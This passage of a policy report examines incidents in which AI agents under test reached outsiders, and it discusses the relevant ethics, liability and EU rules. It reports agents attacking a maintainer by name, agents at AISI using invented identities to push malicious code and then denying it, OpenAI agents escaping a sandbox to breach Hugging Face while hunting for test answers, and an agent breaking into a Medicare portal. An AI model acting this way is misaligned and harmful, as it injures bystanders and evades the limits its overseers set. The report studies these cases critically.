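An instruction is also a weak safeguard. Willison first thought Sage should disable the accounts, then realised an agent with free use of a computer could register for another email service. The project continued after the new rule and was still publishing results in summer 2026, according to AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers*.

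### An agent with no known tester

The email to Pike named the project behind it, and the project's organisers responded within about a day. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the free charting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name, but Shambaugh had nobody to complain to.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, to limit the burden on its volunteers. He had set this task aside for a beginner to learn from, and had spent longer describing it than the code would have taken him to write. About a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. The news site Ars Technica then attributed quotes to him that an AI had made up, and later withdrew the article.

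The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software (The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*). The operator had run the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but did not stop the agent from publishing an attack on someone else. The operator also left the agent running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

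Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh did not know whether a person had ordered the attack, and he thought the answer made little difference to the danger. It does affect blame, since ordering an attack is worse than failing to supervise an agent. But the target cannot pursue either complaint without knowing who the operator is. A site such as GitHub can close an agent's account, but the agent can carry on elsewhere until its operator stops it.

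### Saying that an AI is writing

Labeling each comment as AI-written would have ended the main deception on Reddit. The researchers said this would have made their study unfeasible, which is true if the aim was to measure how well an AI persuades people who think it is human. But they could have pursued that aim with people who had agreed to take part in a study.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants gave informed consent to a study in which they were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI. Researchers can also test false claims on volunteers. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the consent form warned that some information might be inaccurate, and everyone exposed to the false claims received a correction before leaving.

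In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied 3,160 recruited participants who used the team's chatbot. After a month, one group's version began covertly arguing against its members' views on a universal basic income. Over eight weeks this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36.

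The design was expensive. The team built its own chatbot service and paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week, yet 40% of the group never saw the topic mentioned. Recruits also know they are being studied, which the Zurich team wanted to avoid. But r/changemyview isn't much like ordinary life either, since people go there to be argued with. Velez and colleagues found that persuasive conversations rarely arise on their own, while the Reddit experiment started with people who had already asked for one, much as a survey experiment does. Skipping consent therefore added less realism than the experiment's defenders might think.

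The AI Village case shows that labelling a message as AI-generated is not always enough. The email to Pike named an AI model as its sender and told him he was dealing with an AI system, but he objected to receiving it at all. Labels are more useful when the recipient has a rule to apply, as matplotlib did. They would also help more if they named the person or organisation responsible, which "Claude Opus 4.5" and "MJ Rathbun" did not. Jaidka and Ahmed also think disclosure rules are not enough, and suggest that future guidelines may need to include community consultation and a ban on impersonation.

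### Asking first

An opt-in list would have met Pike's objection to being contacted, and some people want to hear from agents. In June 2025, Schiavo described in *PRIMARY HOPE* offering to help AI Village's agents with an event and emailing them three times within a day. Sage could have invited others to sign up and let the agents message only those who did.

Tests are less realistic when agents can write only to people who have volunteered. Volunteers are likely to be curious and patient, so their replies are weak evidence of how strangers would react. *My pitch for the AI Village* argues that the project is valuable partly because its agents can recruit humans, as they could in real life but not in most benchmarks, and because it may reveal abilities that nobody thought to test. An agent limited to a list of volunteers also cannot do tasks that require contacting anyone else, such as checking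 whether a hall is free on Saturday.

Testers could keep some of that realism by letting agents use a public address only for the purpose it was published for. A hall that advertises for bookings has invited enquiries, so an agent with a real booking to make could email it. Pike's address appeared in the record of a code change, which is not an invitation to thank him. Under this rule, agents could still organise an event but could not send unsolicited praise or publicity.

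On Reddit, the moderators could have given a form of collective consent, although they are volunteers and the forum's millions of members did not elect them. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article suggested asking members in advance whether they would, in general, accept deceptive posts for research. Researchers could then reply only to people who had said yes, without telling them when.

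This would have slowed the study, but perhaps not by much. By the same formula, about 66 comments per group are enough to tell the draft's generic rate of 16.8% from its human rate of 2.7%. If one poster in 20 had agreed, the team would have had about 53 posts in four months instead of 1,061, and would have needed about five months to get enough. The researchers could not have known in advance that the effect would be so large, and members who had agreed might have looked out for bots. Members might also have voted no, but expecting a refusal would not have justified failing to ask them.

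### Reading each message before it goes out

The Zurich researchers already used the human review that Willison recommends. They checked every comment and still let an AI pose as a rape survivor. They were reviewing their own experiment, and they wanted comments that changed minds. Human review protects strangers only if the reviewer has clear standards and little stake in the result.

An ordinary check would have caught many of AI Village's false claims, since anyone who had read Heifer's replies would have known that the charity had declined. Reviewing 300 emails at two minutes each takes ten hours, and the tester would have done that work instead of the strangers.

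Sage would have lost the chance to watch agents deal with the outside world unattended, but its research depended on this less than one might expect. The evidence that agents invent endorsements was the text of their emails, most of which reached nobody. Emails held before sending would have provided the same evidence. The tester would lose the replies, which can matter, since Heifer's refusal set off the worst exaggerations. But a researcher could write a similar refusal and give it to the agents before letting them contact a real charity.

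Requiring human approval might not have stopped the email to Pike, because it was polite and a reviewer could well have approved it. But a person would then have chosen to send it and could have been held accountable for it.

Approval also covers only the channels that somebody controls. Matplotlib's rule requiring human involvement kept the agent's code out of the library, but the attack on Shambaugh appeared on the agent's own blog, where the rule did not apply.

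## Security tests of AI agents that reached outsiders

Security tests of AI agents are not supposed to involve outsiders, unlike AI Village, which let its agents write to strangers. The tester gives an agent a simulated network to break into and measures how far it gets, to learn what a criminal could do with the same model. In the summer of 2026, several testers disclosed that agents in such tests had reached real people or organisations. The testers included the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, and the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI.

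AISI and OpenAI had not planned to contact the people their agents attacked, so they had nobody to ask for consent. Outsiders' protection depended on how well the testers confined the agents and how quickly they noticed when the confinement failed.

### The UK institute's evaluation

AISI ran its challenge 122 times with seven models to compare an old simulated network with a new one. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. All 19 occurred between 25 and 28 July 2026.

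Most of the actions were part of one effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. According to a diagram from AISI's technical report, described by Willison (2026), the agent apparently mistook a public open-source project for part of its task and spent about a day and a half trying to get malicious code into it. The agent contacted the project's maintainers under invented names and used a second false account to vouch for its own code. A maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who distrusted the code opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. When a user warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it.

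AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, which is fair if harm means damaged computers or stolen data. But it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance instead of a technical barrier. The maintainer and the suspicious user had to spend time and skill preventing harm from a government test they did not know about.

GPT-5.6 Sol's two out-of-bounds actions came from one run, so the other nine runs with such actions must have been among Mythos 5's 43. That is about one Mythos 5 run in five, compared with one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no such actions in 44 runs, but by the rule of three, their true rate could still be as high as nearly 7%. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

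### The choices behind it

AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It also had the developers' safety filters switched off, because blocking dangerous requests would prevent testers from seeing what a model can do. Both choices were common among organisations that test advanced models.

Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* notes that AISI did not tell the agents what they were forbidden to do online. AISI said it had not seemed clear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions. Some task prompts also contained mistakes that led agents to believe they could not solve the challenge by the intended route. These mistakes do not fully explain why agents went out of bounds, since they also did so in some runs where they had everything they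 needed.

Nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general network monitoring flagged it on the morning of 28 July.

AISI's most important admission is that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The same procedure had become more dangerous because the models had improved, and a tester who looks only for changes in the procedure will miss this.

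Willison, who had also criticised AI Village's emails, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and disabled filters. AISI could have restricted the access, as it already did with fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. Agents can still download the tools they need from a list of approved sites or a stored copy. Restrictions make a test less realistic, because a real attacker could go anywhere, but this evaluation compared two simulated networks, which did not require an agent to be able to write to strangers.

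A short trial with somebody watching would probably have revealed the problem too. If each Mythos 5 run had a 9 in 43 chance of going out of bounds, the chance that at least one of ten runs would do so is 1 − (34/43)¹⁰, or about 90%. The true figure is somewhat lower because some later agents built on what earlier ones left behind.

### What the agents took their targets to be

The agents may not have recognised that their targets were real. AISI says its evidence is mixed and that it cannot tell when the agent understood it was acting in the real world. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged GitHub, which hosts the project, to be "genuinely real". The agent still seems to have treated the developers there as part of the exercise.

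Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They rebuilt the evaluation with simulated targets and asked the model what was in scope. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though less markedly.

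These results give testers little reason to rely on a model's restraint. If a model readily concludes that everyone it meets during a test is part of the test, it may disregard the effects of its actions on a real maintainer. Asking the model beforehand whether an action would hurt someone is also an unreliable check, since the model sometimes answered correctly and took the action anyway.

The replication also weakens a possible defence of the original set-up. AISI argues that it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour before more capable models are widely deployed. That is a good reason to run such tests, but Järviniemi and colleagues produced the same pattern without involving outsiders. They had the advantage of knowing what to look for, and a model's behaviour towards simulated people is harder to interpret. However, the live incident left much the same uncertainty about what the agent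 believed.

Experts disagree about how much to blame the AI agents. In Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" obscures the human decisions that made the incident possible. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, is more worried that the agents repeatedly used unauthorised routes. He says AI companies have a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to prevent this but still cannot.

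The two views are compatible and have the same implication for bystanders. If Hobbhahn is right that training does not yet reliably produce agents that stay within bounds, the people who connect those agents to the internet bear more responsibility for containing them.

### Containment and review at AISI

AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Later that day it disabled access to the tested models for all its users and briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, Out-Law reports. Before publishing its account in early August, AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left on the site and to notify the users the agents had dealt with. It also contacted other affected parties. The people involved learned about a week after the event that they had been arguing with software run by a government institute.

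AISI promised to require staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. It also promised live monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions, checks that tasks can be solved in the intended way, and an audit of earlier evaluations for incidents it may have missed. In October, AISI (2026) reported extensive work since the incident on security, sandboxing (isolating agents from other systems) and monitoring.

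The public evidence comes mainly from AISI, which ran the test, and Anthropic, which made the model and did its own analysis of the model's behaviour. AISI planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, but METR does not appear to have published one by early December.

Parliament paid more attention to OpenAI's incident than to the one at the government's own institute. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister on 4 September to ask what reporting requirements applied to incidents such as OpenAI's. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), did not mention the institute's incident. On 18 November another committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists gaps in the UK's approach to AI, including enforceable containment, mandatory incident reporting, a power to stop dangerous activity, and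 liability and redress.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Unlike AISI, OpenAI meant to keep its agents off the internet. It was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking challenges, inside sandboxes that could install software only through an internal service. In July the agents broke through that service, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for material that would help them pass the test.

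OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier warnings. In May, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began leaving messages in the internal service, and a team noticed some of this activity, along with unauthorised internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity brought the service down, and OpenAI found that the agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI fixed the weakness they had used and resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents were reaching the internet again.

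The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Agents ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the agents had also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents also used login details that people had accidentally left exposed online, an account at a second storage service, and a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

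Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. After further alerts on 19 July, OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and informed Hugging Face, a week after the intrusion ended. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI had the agents' records throughout, and Hugging Face had to defend itself against an unknown intruder for days when one call could have got the test switched off. A week was a long time in this case, even though it is short by the standards of computer crime, where victims may never learn who attacked them.

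### METR's investigation

OpenAI invited METR to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

The agents had been instructed to use only one specified weakness in the target program and told that any other approach would fail. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope but joined the attack anyway. Telling AISI's agents what was off limits might therefore not have been enough.

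As at AISI, some of the tasks were faulty. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way, and OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so thousands of them probably had no legitimate solution to find. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the answer the test required. They kept going because they wrongly believed that OpenAI would also check how they had obtained it, and this misunderstanding was largely why they attacked Hugging Face.

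The number of agents matters as much as the behaviour of each. If each run has a probability p of reaching an outsider and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching an outsider, a test of 122 runs has about an 11% chance of reaching at least one, and a test of 10,000 runs will almost certainly do so. A company that runs agents in such numbers needs a barrier that protects outsiders even when an agent misbehaves, because making misconduct rare is not enough.

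METR took no payment but accepted computing credits and used an estimated $400,000 worth. OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, which excluded the warnings in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report, although METR says that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it misled them.

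None of the seven questions in METR's remit concerned who had been affected or how soon OpenAI told them, and OpenAI's response to the incident was out of scope. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB could examine Uber's staffing, supervision and safety culture even if Uber disliked the findings. METR, by contrast, investigated at OpenAI's invitation, and acknowledges that it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

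### The Medicare portal

Another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website in June, but nobody outside the company knew. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the events based on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or other personal information. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the same about personal information in SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese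 reveals* (2026).

This case fits Mitchell's explanation less well, because nobody had asked the agent to hack anything. It ran into an obstacle while doing ordinary research. Strict containment would not have prevented the incident if testers used it only for security evaluations.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of "billions" of past runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an address where the public reports security flaws, and staff did not see it for almost 36 hours. Albanese's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

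| | AISI's test | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents acted | 25–28 July | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| Tester made the connection | 28 July | 20 July | By 12 August |
| Outsiders told | By early August | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public told of the tester's role | Early August | 21 July | Late September |

In *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, Kobie (2026) reports that Albanese criticised how long notice of the breach took. He complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and described the breach in a speech at the United Nations. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems may have been compromised. Australia set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

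### What outsiders are entitled to hear

Data breach laws generally require the organisation that held the data to report the breach. In the European Union, for example, a company normally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to tell the regulator. These laws are designed for intruders who are criminals and will keep quiet. When the intruder is a tester's agent, the tester may know what happened long before the victim does, but these laws do not require the tester to tell the victim.

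California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. But the law counts a loss of control as critical only if it causes death or injury, and the report goes to the state instead of the victim.

A tester can warn the victim of a flaw privately and correct the details later. An early notice can be wrong, and publicizing a flaw before it is fixed can help criminals, but neither risk justifies withholding a private warning. Services Australia could have closed the hole in its portal in August if OpenAI had sent the right person a two-sentence warning.

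Notifying people also depends on someone searching the records. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic discovered a fourth incident from its own tests, which had happened in January. It then scanned about 481 million records for similar cases. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected, but those affected in January waited at least seven months because nobody had searched the relevant files.

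### Why research ethics review barely reaches these tests

Someone filling in an ethics application for AISI's evaluation could honestly have written that it involved no people, because the object of study was a model and the setting was a simulated network. Even the maintainer who argued with the agent would probably not have counted as a human subject under the US definition, since the testers wanted to learn about the agent. The University of Minnesota's board made a similar judgement about the Linux study, even though the researchers in that case knew whom they were deceiving.

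The US rules would not have applied anyway, because AISI is a British government body and a company such as OpenAI can test its models with its own money. British law requires ethics review mainly for medical research and a few other kinds of study, and universities and funders require it more widely through their own policies. AISI's incident report discusses security controls in detail but does not mention an ethics review.

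SACHRP's advice on non-subjects comes closer, but a board cannot weigh an exposure that nobody has foreseen. Mollen's identification problem is also extreme when the agent chooses the outsiders. A board could still have asked whether the agent could contact anyone outside the test, as the agent at AISI could.

### The Menlo Report

Computer security researchers have had their own ethical guidance since 2012, when the US Department of Homeland Security published the Menlo Report. The report, whose lead authors were David Dittrich and Erin Kenneally, adapts the Belmont Report of 1979, which underlies the US rules on human subjects. It responded to studies in which researchers could affect thousands of strangers' computers without meeting the owners. In 2009, for instance, a team at the University of California, Santa Barbara took control of a criminal network of hijacked computers for ten days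 and had to avoid anything that might damage the victims' machines.

The Menlo Report keeps the Belmont Report's three principles (respect for persons, beneficence and justice) and adds a fourth, respect for law and public interest. Its main change for bystanders is to have researchers consider everyone their work may affect, including people it does not target. It puts less weight on whether someone meets the legal definition of a human subject than on whether the research could harm them.

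Respect for persons normally requires informed consent. AISI could not have asked for consent from people it had not thought of, but it could have built a dummy software project and invited maintainers to take part, telling them that some contributions would come from agents. Where that is impractical, respect for persons supports confining the agent so that it meets only people who have agreed.

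Under the principle of beneficence, researchers should systematically assess possible harms and benefits, reduce the harms, and plan for any harm that still occurs. AISI fell short on assessment because its judgement about internet access was outdated. OpenAI's decision of 27 June fell short on planning, because staff had found a test behaving in ways its designers had not intended, but no rule required them to stop it. AISI did better at responding once the alarm was raised.

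Justice concerns who bears the burdens and who benefits. Open-source maintainers bore the burdens in the Linux study, in Shambaugh's dispute with an agent and in this case, because their projects accept contributions from anyone. Governments, AI companies and the public benefit from knowing what a model can do. A tester who relies on maintainers' vigilance is using a group that already gives away much of its work.

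Under the fourth principle, researchers should check the law, be open about their methods and results, and answer for what they do. AISI published a frank account of its own mistakes within about a week. OpenAI's technical report is also frank, but according to California's complaint, the company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 cases of losing control of agents during testing and had publicly disclosed 27.

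The Menlo Report was written for researchers who choose their own actions, but an agent can do things its tester never considered. Its principles still work if the tester assesses everything the agent could reach, rather than what its task requires. Enforcement is a more serious weakness, because the Menlo Report is only guidance. Some academic conferences ask authors about research ethics, but a company can test an agent internally without ever submitting a paper.

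### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices, according to Huo (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. The allegation is untested in court, but the warnings OpenAI itself has described will make it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen trouble.

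California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, a legal claim that covers interference with rights shared by a community. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The incidents at AISI and Anthropic support the spokesperson's point that the problem is widespread, but they do not explain why OpenAI left a test running after its own staff had investigated it.

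Bonta wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could instead count each person the company misled as a violation, which could make the total enormous. Civil penalties go to public funds, not to Hugging Face or the people whose accounts the agents used.

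### Liability for what nobody intended

In *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier described OpenAI "not being arrested for illegal hacking" as a test of its power. A prosecutor would also face a legal obstacle, because the main US law against hacking generally applies only when somebody intentionally or knowingly accesses a computer without permission, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems.

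Hugging Face could sue for negligence, but it would have to show that OpenAI was careless, and US courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in such cases. A maintainer who lost an afternoon would have little reason to sue.

The SAFE AI Act, a proposal in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, including attacks that nobody meant an agent to carry out. As of 4 December 2026 the proposal was a discussion draft with one Republican backer, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, and it would not override stronger state laws.

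The best argument for such a rule is that usually only the developer can prevent the harm. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI built its sandbox. If OpenAI had to pay for the consequences, it would have a financial reason to stop a suspicious run and would not need a regulator to tell it which precautions to take.

Opponents can answer that liability may discourage the tests that reveal dangerous behaviour, since the developer that looks hardest for it runs the most risk of an accident. A company might also search its records less thoroughly if every incident it found led to a claim. The first objection is weaker if the developer is also liable after release, when many more people use the model and an undiscovered fault could cost far more. The second is more serious, and a liability rule would probably need a separate duty to report incidents.

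In AISI's case, Anthropic developed Mythos 5, but AISI opened the internet connection, wrote the faulty prompts and ran the test without live monitoring. A rule aimed only at developers would penalize Anthropic for AISI's choices. Anthropic might respond by insisting on better containment before lending a model to a tester, which would help outsiders. It might instead refuse to lend models with the filters off, which would leave governments knowing less about what those models can do.

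## The European Union's rules for testing AI in real-world conditions

Articles 60 and 61 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, require a company to get a regulator's approval to test certain AI systems on the public, and informed consent from the people who take part. These rules have applied since 2 August 2026. *Recital 141*, an explanatory passage of the Act, presents them as a way to bring AI systems to market faster while protecting the people affected. AISI and OpenAI did not need a regulator's approval for the security tests that reached outsiders.

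The consent rule is stricter than the American one in some respects, but it protects only "subjects", and the Act's definition of that word probably leaves out many bystanders.

### Which tests the rules cover

Article 60 applies to high-risk AI systems, which the Act identifies through two lists. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and employment, according to *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024), a guide by the law firm WilmerHale. Annex I lists product laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale.

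An agent that sends thank-you emails to programmers is on neither list, so Article 60 would not have protected Rob Pike. The Act does not specify conditions for companies that test such a system on the public.

The Act also exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. This is nearly the reverse of the American position, where federal rules cover much university research but not most company tests.

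Section A of Annex I includes the laws on medical devices, lifts and toys, and Article 60 covers high-risk AI in these products. Section B includes the laws on cars, trains and aircraft. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery, which includes most robots, to Section B. It also added Article 60a, which lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world tests of Section B systems. A state that allows them must adopt a framework that includes most of Article 60's conditions.

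### What the tester must do

The tester first writes a plan describing the test's aims, methods, location, duration, monitoring and "population", meaning the people involved. The plan goes to the market surveillance authority, a national regulator that checks products, in the country where the test will take place. Under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, the test is approved if the authority does not answer within 30 days, provided national law recognises approval by silence. An overworked authority could therefore approve a face-recognition trial without reading the plan. Article 60a is stricter on this point because the tester and the authority must agree on the plan.

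Article 60 does not require an ethics review of its own, but it preserves any review that other laws demand.

The tester must also register the test in an EU database. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 9* lists the contents of the entry, including an identification number and the tester's contact details. Only the authorities and the Commission can see the entry unless the tester agrees to publish it, so a resident who notices a strange machine in her library may be unable to find the test in the database.

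A test may last up to six months. The tester can extend it by up to six more without new approval, but must first notify the authority and explain why. Coco's robot trial in Chicago has already lasted more than twice the EU's one-year maximum.

During the test, the tester and any organisation using the system must supervise it through people with suitable qualifications, training and authority. People must also be able to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. This condition suits a recruitment program, because an employer can reconsider a rejected applicant, but a collision cannot be undone. Article 60a omits the condition, which is understandable for cars and robots, but the EU could have required a reliable way of stopping the machine instead. The article only calls in general terms for states to provide a high level of protection.

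The rules require appropriate protection for test subjects who are vulnerable because of age or disability. Because this requirement refers to subjects, it may not cover a wheelchair user who meets a test robot by chance.

Other conditions protect everyone. The tester must report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to anyone's health and breaches of fundamental rights law. The deadline is usually 15 days, or ten days after a death. The tester must also reduce the danger immediately, or suspend or end the test. Near misses do not count as serious incidents, so the tester need not report that a robot narrowly avoided a child.

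The authority can inspect a test without warning and can suspend or end it. Under Article 85 of the text from the Council of the European Union, anyone with grounds to think a tester has broken the Act may complain to the authority, which must take the complaint into account but does not have to stop the test. Emily Ackerman had less recourse in Pittsburgh, where the university sent complaints to the robots' maker.

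### Who pays for harm during a test

The tester is liable for damage under existing EU and national law, whether or not the injured person was a test subject. But a bystander may find it hard to use the most helpful of those laws, the EU's new product liability directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, an injured person need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. However, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, and a tester could argue that this is true of a prototype.

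The AI Act gives this argument some support, because a test that meets the conditions does not count as placing a system on the market or putting it into service. But this rule applies only for the Act's own purposes, so a court could still decide that the directive applies. If the tester won, the bystander would often have to prove carelessness under national law.

### What consent must contain

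The tester must get consent before a person takes part. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61* requires clear, concise information about the test's nature and aims and "the possible inconvenience" of participating. The tester must also explain the test's conditions, how long participation will last, and how to ask for the system's decisions to be reversed or disregarded. Participants receive the test's identification number, a contact address and a dated copy of their consent.

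Article 61 refers to "inconvenience," a mild word for what a high-risk system might do to someone, and does not use the word "risk." US rules require researchers to describe foreseeable risks. The difference is probably smaller than the wording suggests, because the Act's definition of informed consent covers every aspect of the test that is relevant to a person's decision, which certainly includes a serious risk of injury.

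Subjects can refuse or withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage. They can also demand the immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data, although withdrawal does not undo what the tester has already done.

Only law enforcement may test a system without consent, and only if asking for consent would make the test impossible. Police must then delete the subjects' personal data after the test, and neither the test nor its outcome may have a negative effect on the subjects. Taken literally, this means that officers testing a system that spots wanted people could not arrest someone it recognised. The Act's bans still apply, including its tight limits on live face recognition by police in public places.

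Other testers have no equivalent of the American waiver of consent for low-risk studies that would be impracticable if consent were required. A company cannot skip consent on the grounds that asking people would spoil its results. This protects subjects well, but it also gives testers a strong reason to argue that the people around a test are not subjects.

### Who counts as a subject

Article 3 defines a subject as "a natural person who participates in testing in real-world conditions", according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The article does not define participation.

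On a narrow reading, people participate only if they knowingly take some role in the test, for example by signing up to use the system. Article 61 fits this reading because it requires testers to give participants a copy of their consent form, which they cannot do for somebody who is just walking past. The Act's drafters also used a different term, "affected persons", when setting out its general scope, but they did not require consent from all affected persons.

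The exception for law enforcement, by contrast, suggests that people can participate in a test without knowing about it. It applies when asking for consent would prevent the test, and it calls the people who have not been asked "subjects". If that includes someone whom a police camera scans without her knowledge, then a person can be a subject without having taken on any role in the test.

A middle reading fits both provisions better. A person participates if the system is meant to produce a result about them, whether or not they signed up. Under this reading, the person scanned by the police camera is a subject, but somebody who steps aside for a delivery robot is not, because the robot's purpose is to deliver a parcel. The distinction would not always be clear, since a robot's software also predicts where pedestrians will walk, and a lawyer could call that a result about them.

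The broadest reading would count everyone affected by a test as a subject. It would protect bystanders best, but without a waiver it would rule out most tests on a street, where testers cannot identify everyone in advance. Courts are unlikely to adopt this reading, because the rules were written to allow testing in open settings and it would make them nearly useless there.

### A face-recognition trial in a town hall

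Suppose a company wants to test a camera system that recognises visitors in a town hall lobby and directs them to their appointments. The system is high-risk because it identifies people biometrically at a distance. The company recruits 200 regular visitors, who give full consent and supply photographs.

Another 2,000 people cross the lobby each day. The system must scan their faces too, to check whether they are on its list. Over 125 working days, or about six months, it makes 250,000 scans of people who never signed up. If it wrongly matches one in a thousand of these scans to someone on the list, it makes 250 false identifications.

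On the narrow reading, only the 200 volunteers are subjects. The other visitors have no right under Article 61 to be told about the test, refuse it or have their data deleted. Staff must still be able to disregard a false identification, because that condition does not depend on who counts as a subject. On the middle reading, everyone the camera scans is a subject, since the system decides whether each of them is on the list. The company would then need consent from all of them before they entered the lobby.

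The company could avoid the problem by putting the camera at a separate entrance for volunteers. The test would be less realistic, because the system would no longer have to pick volunteers out of a crowd. The company could partly make up for this by adding paid participants who are not on the list.

Now suppose the company tests a wheeled guide robot in the same lobby, under a national framework for machinery. The 200 volunteers ask it for directions, and everyone else has to walk round it. On the narrow and middle readings, an elderly man who trips over it is not a subject. He can claim compensation, and the company must report a serious injury, but nobody had to ask for his consent or warn him beforehand.

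### What data protection law adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, applies to tests as well as finished products. It protects anyone who can be identified from the data, including people in the footage who are not subjects of the test. The Digital Omnibus on AI left this protection in place for real-world tests.

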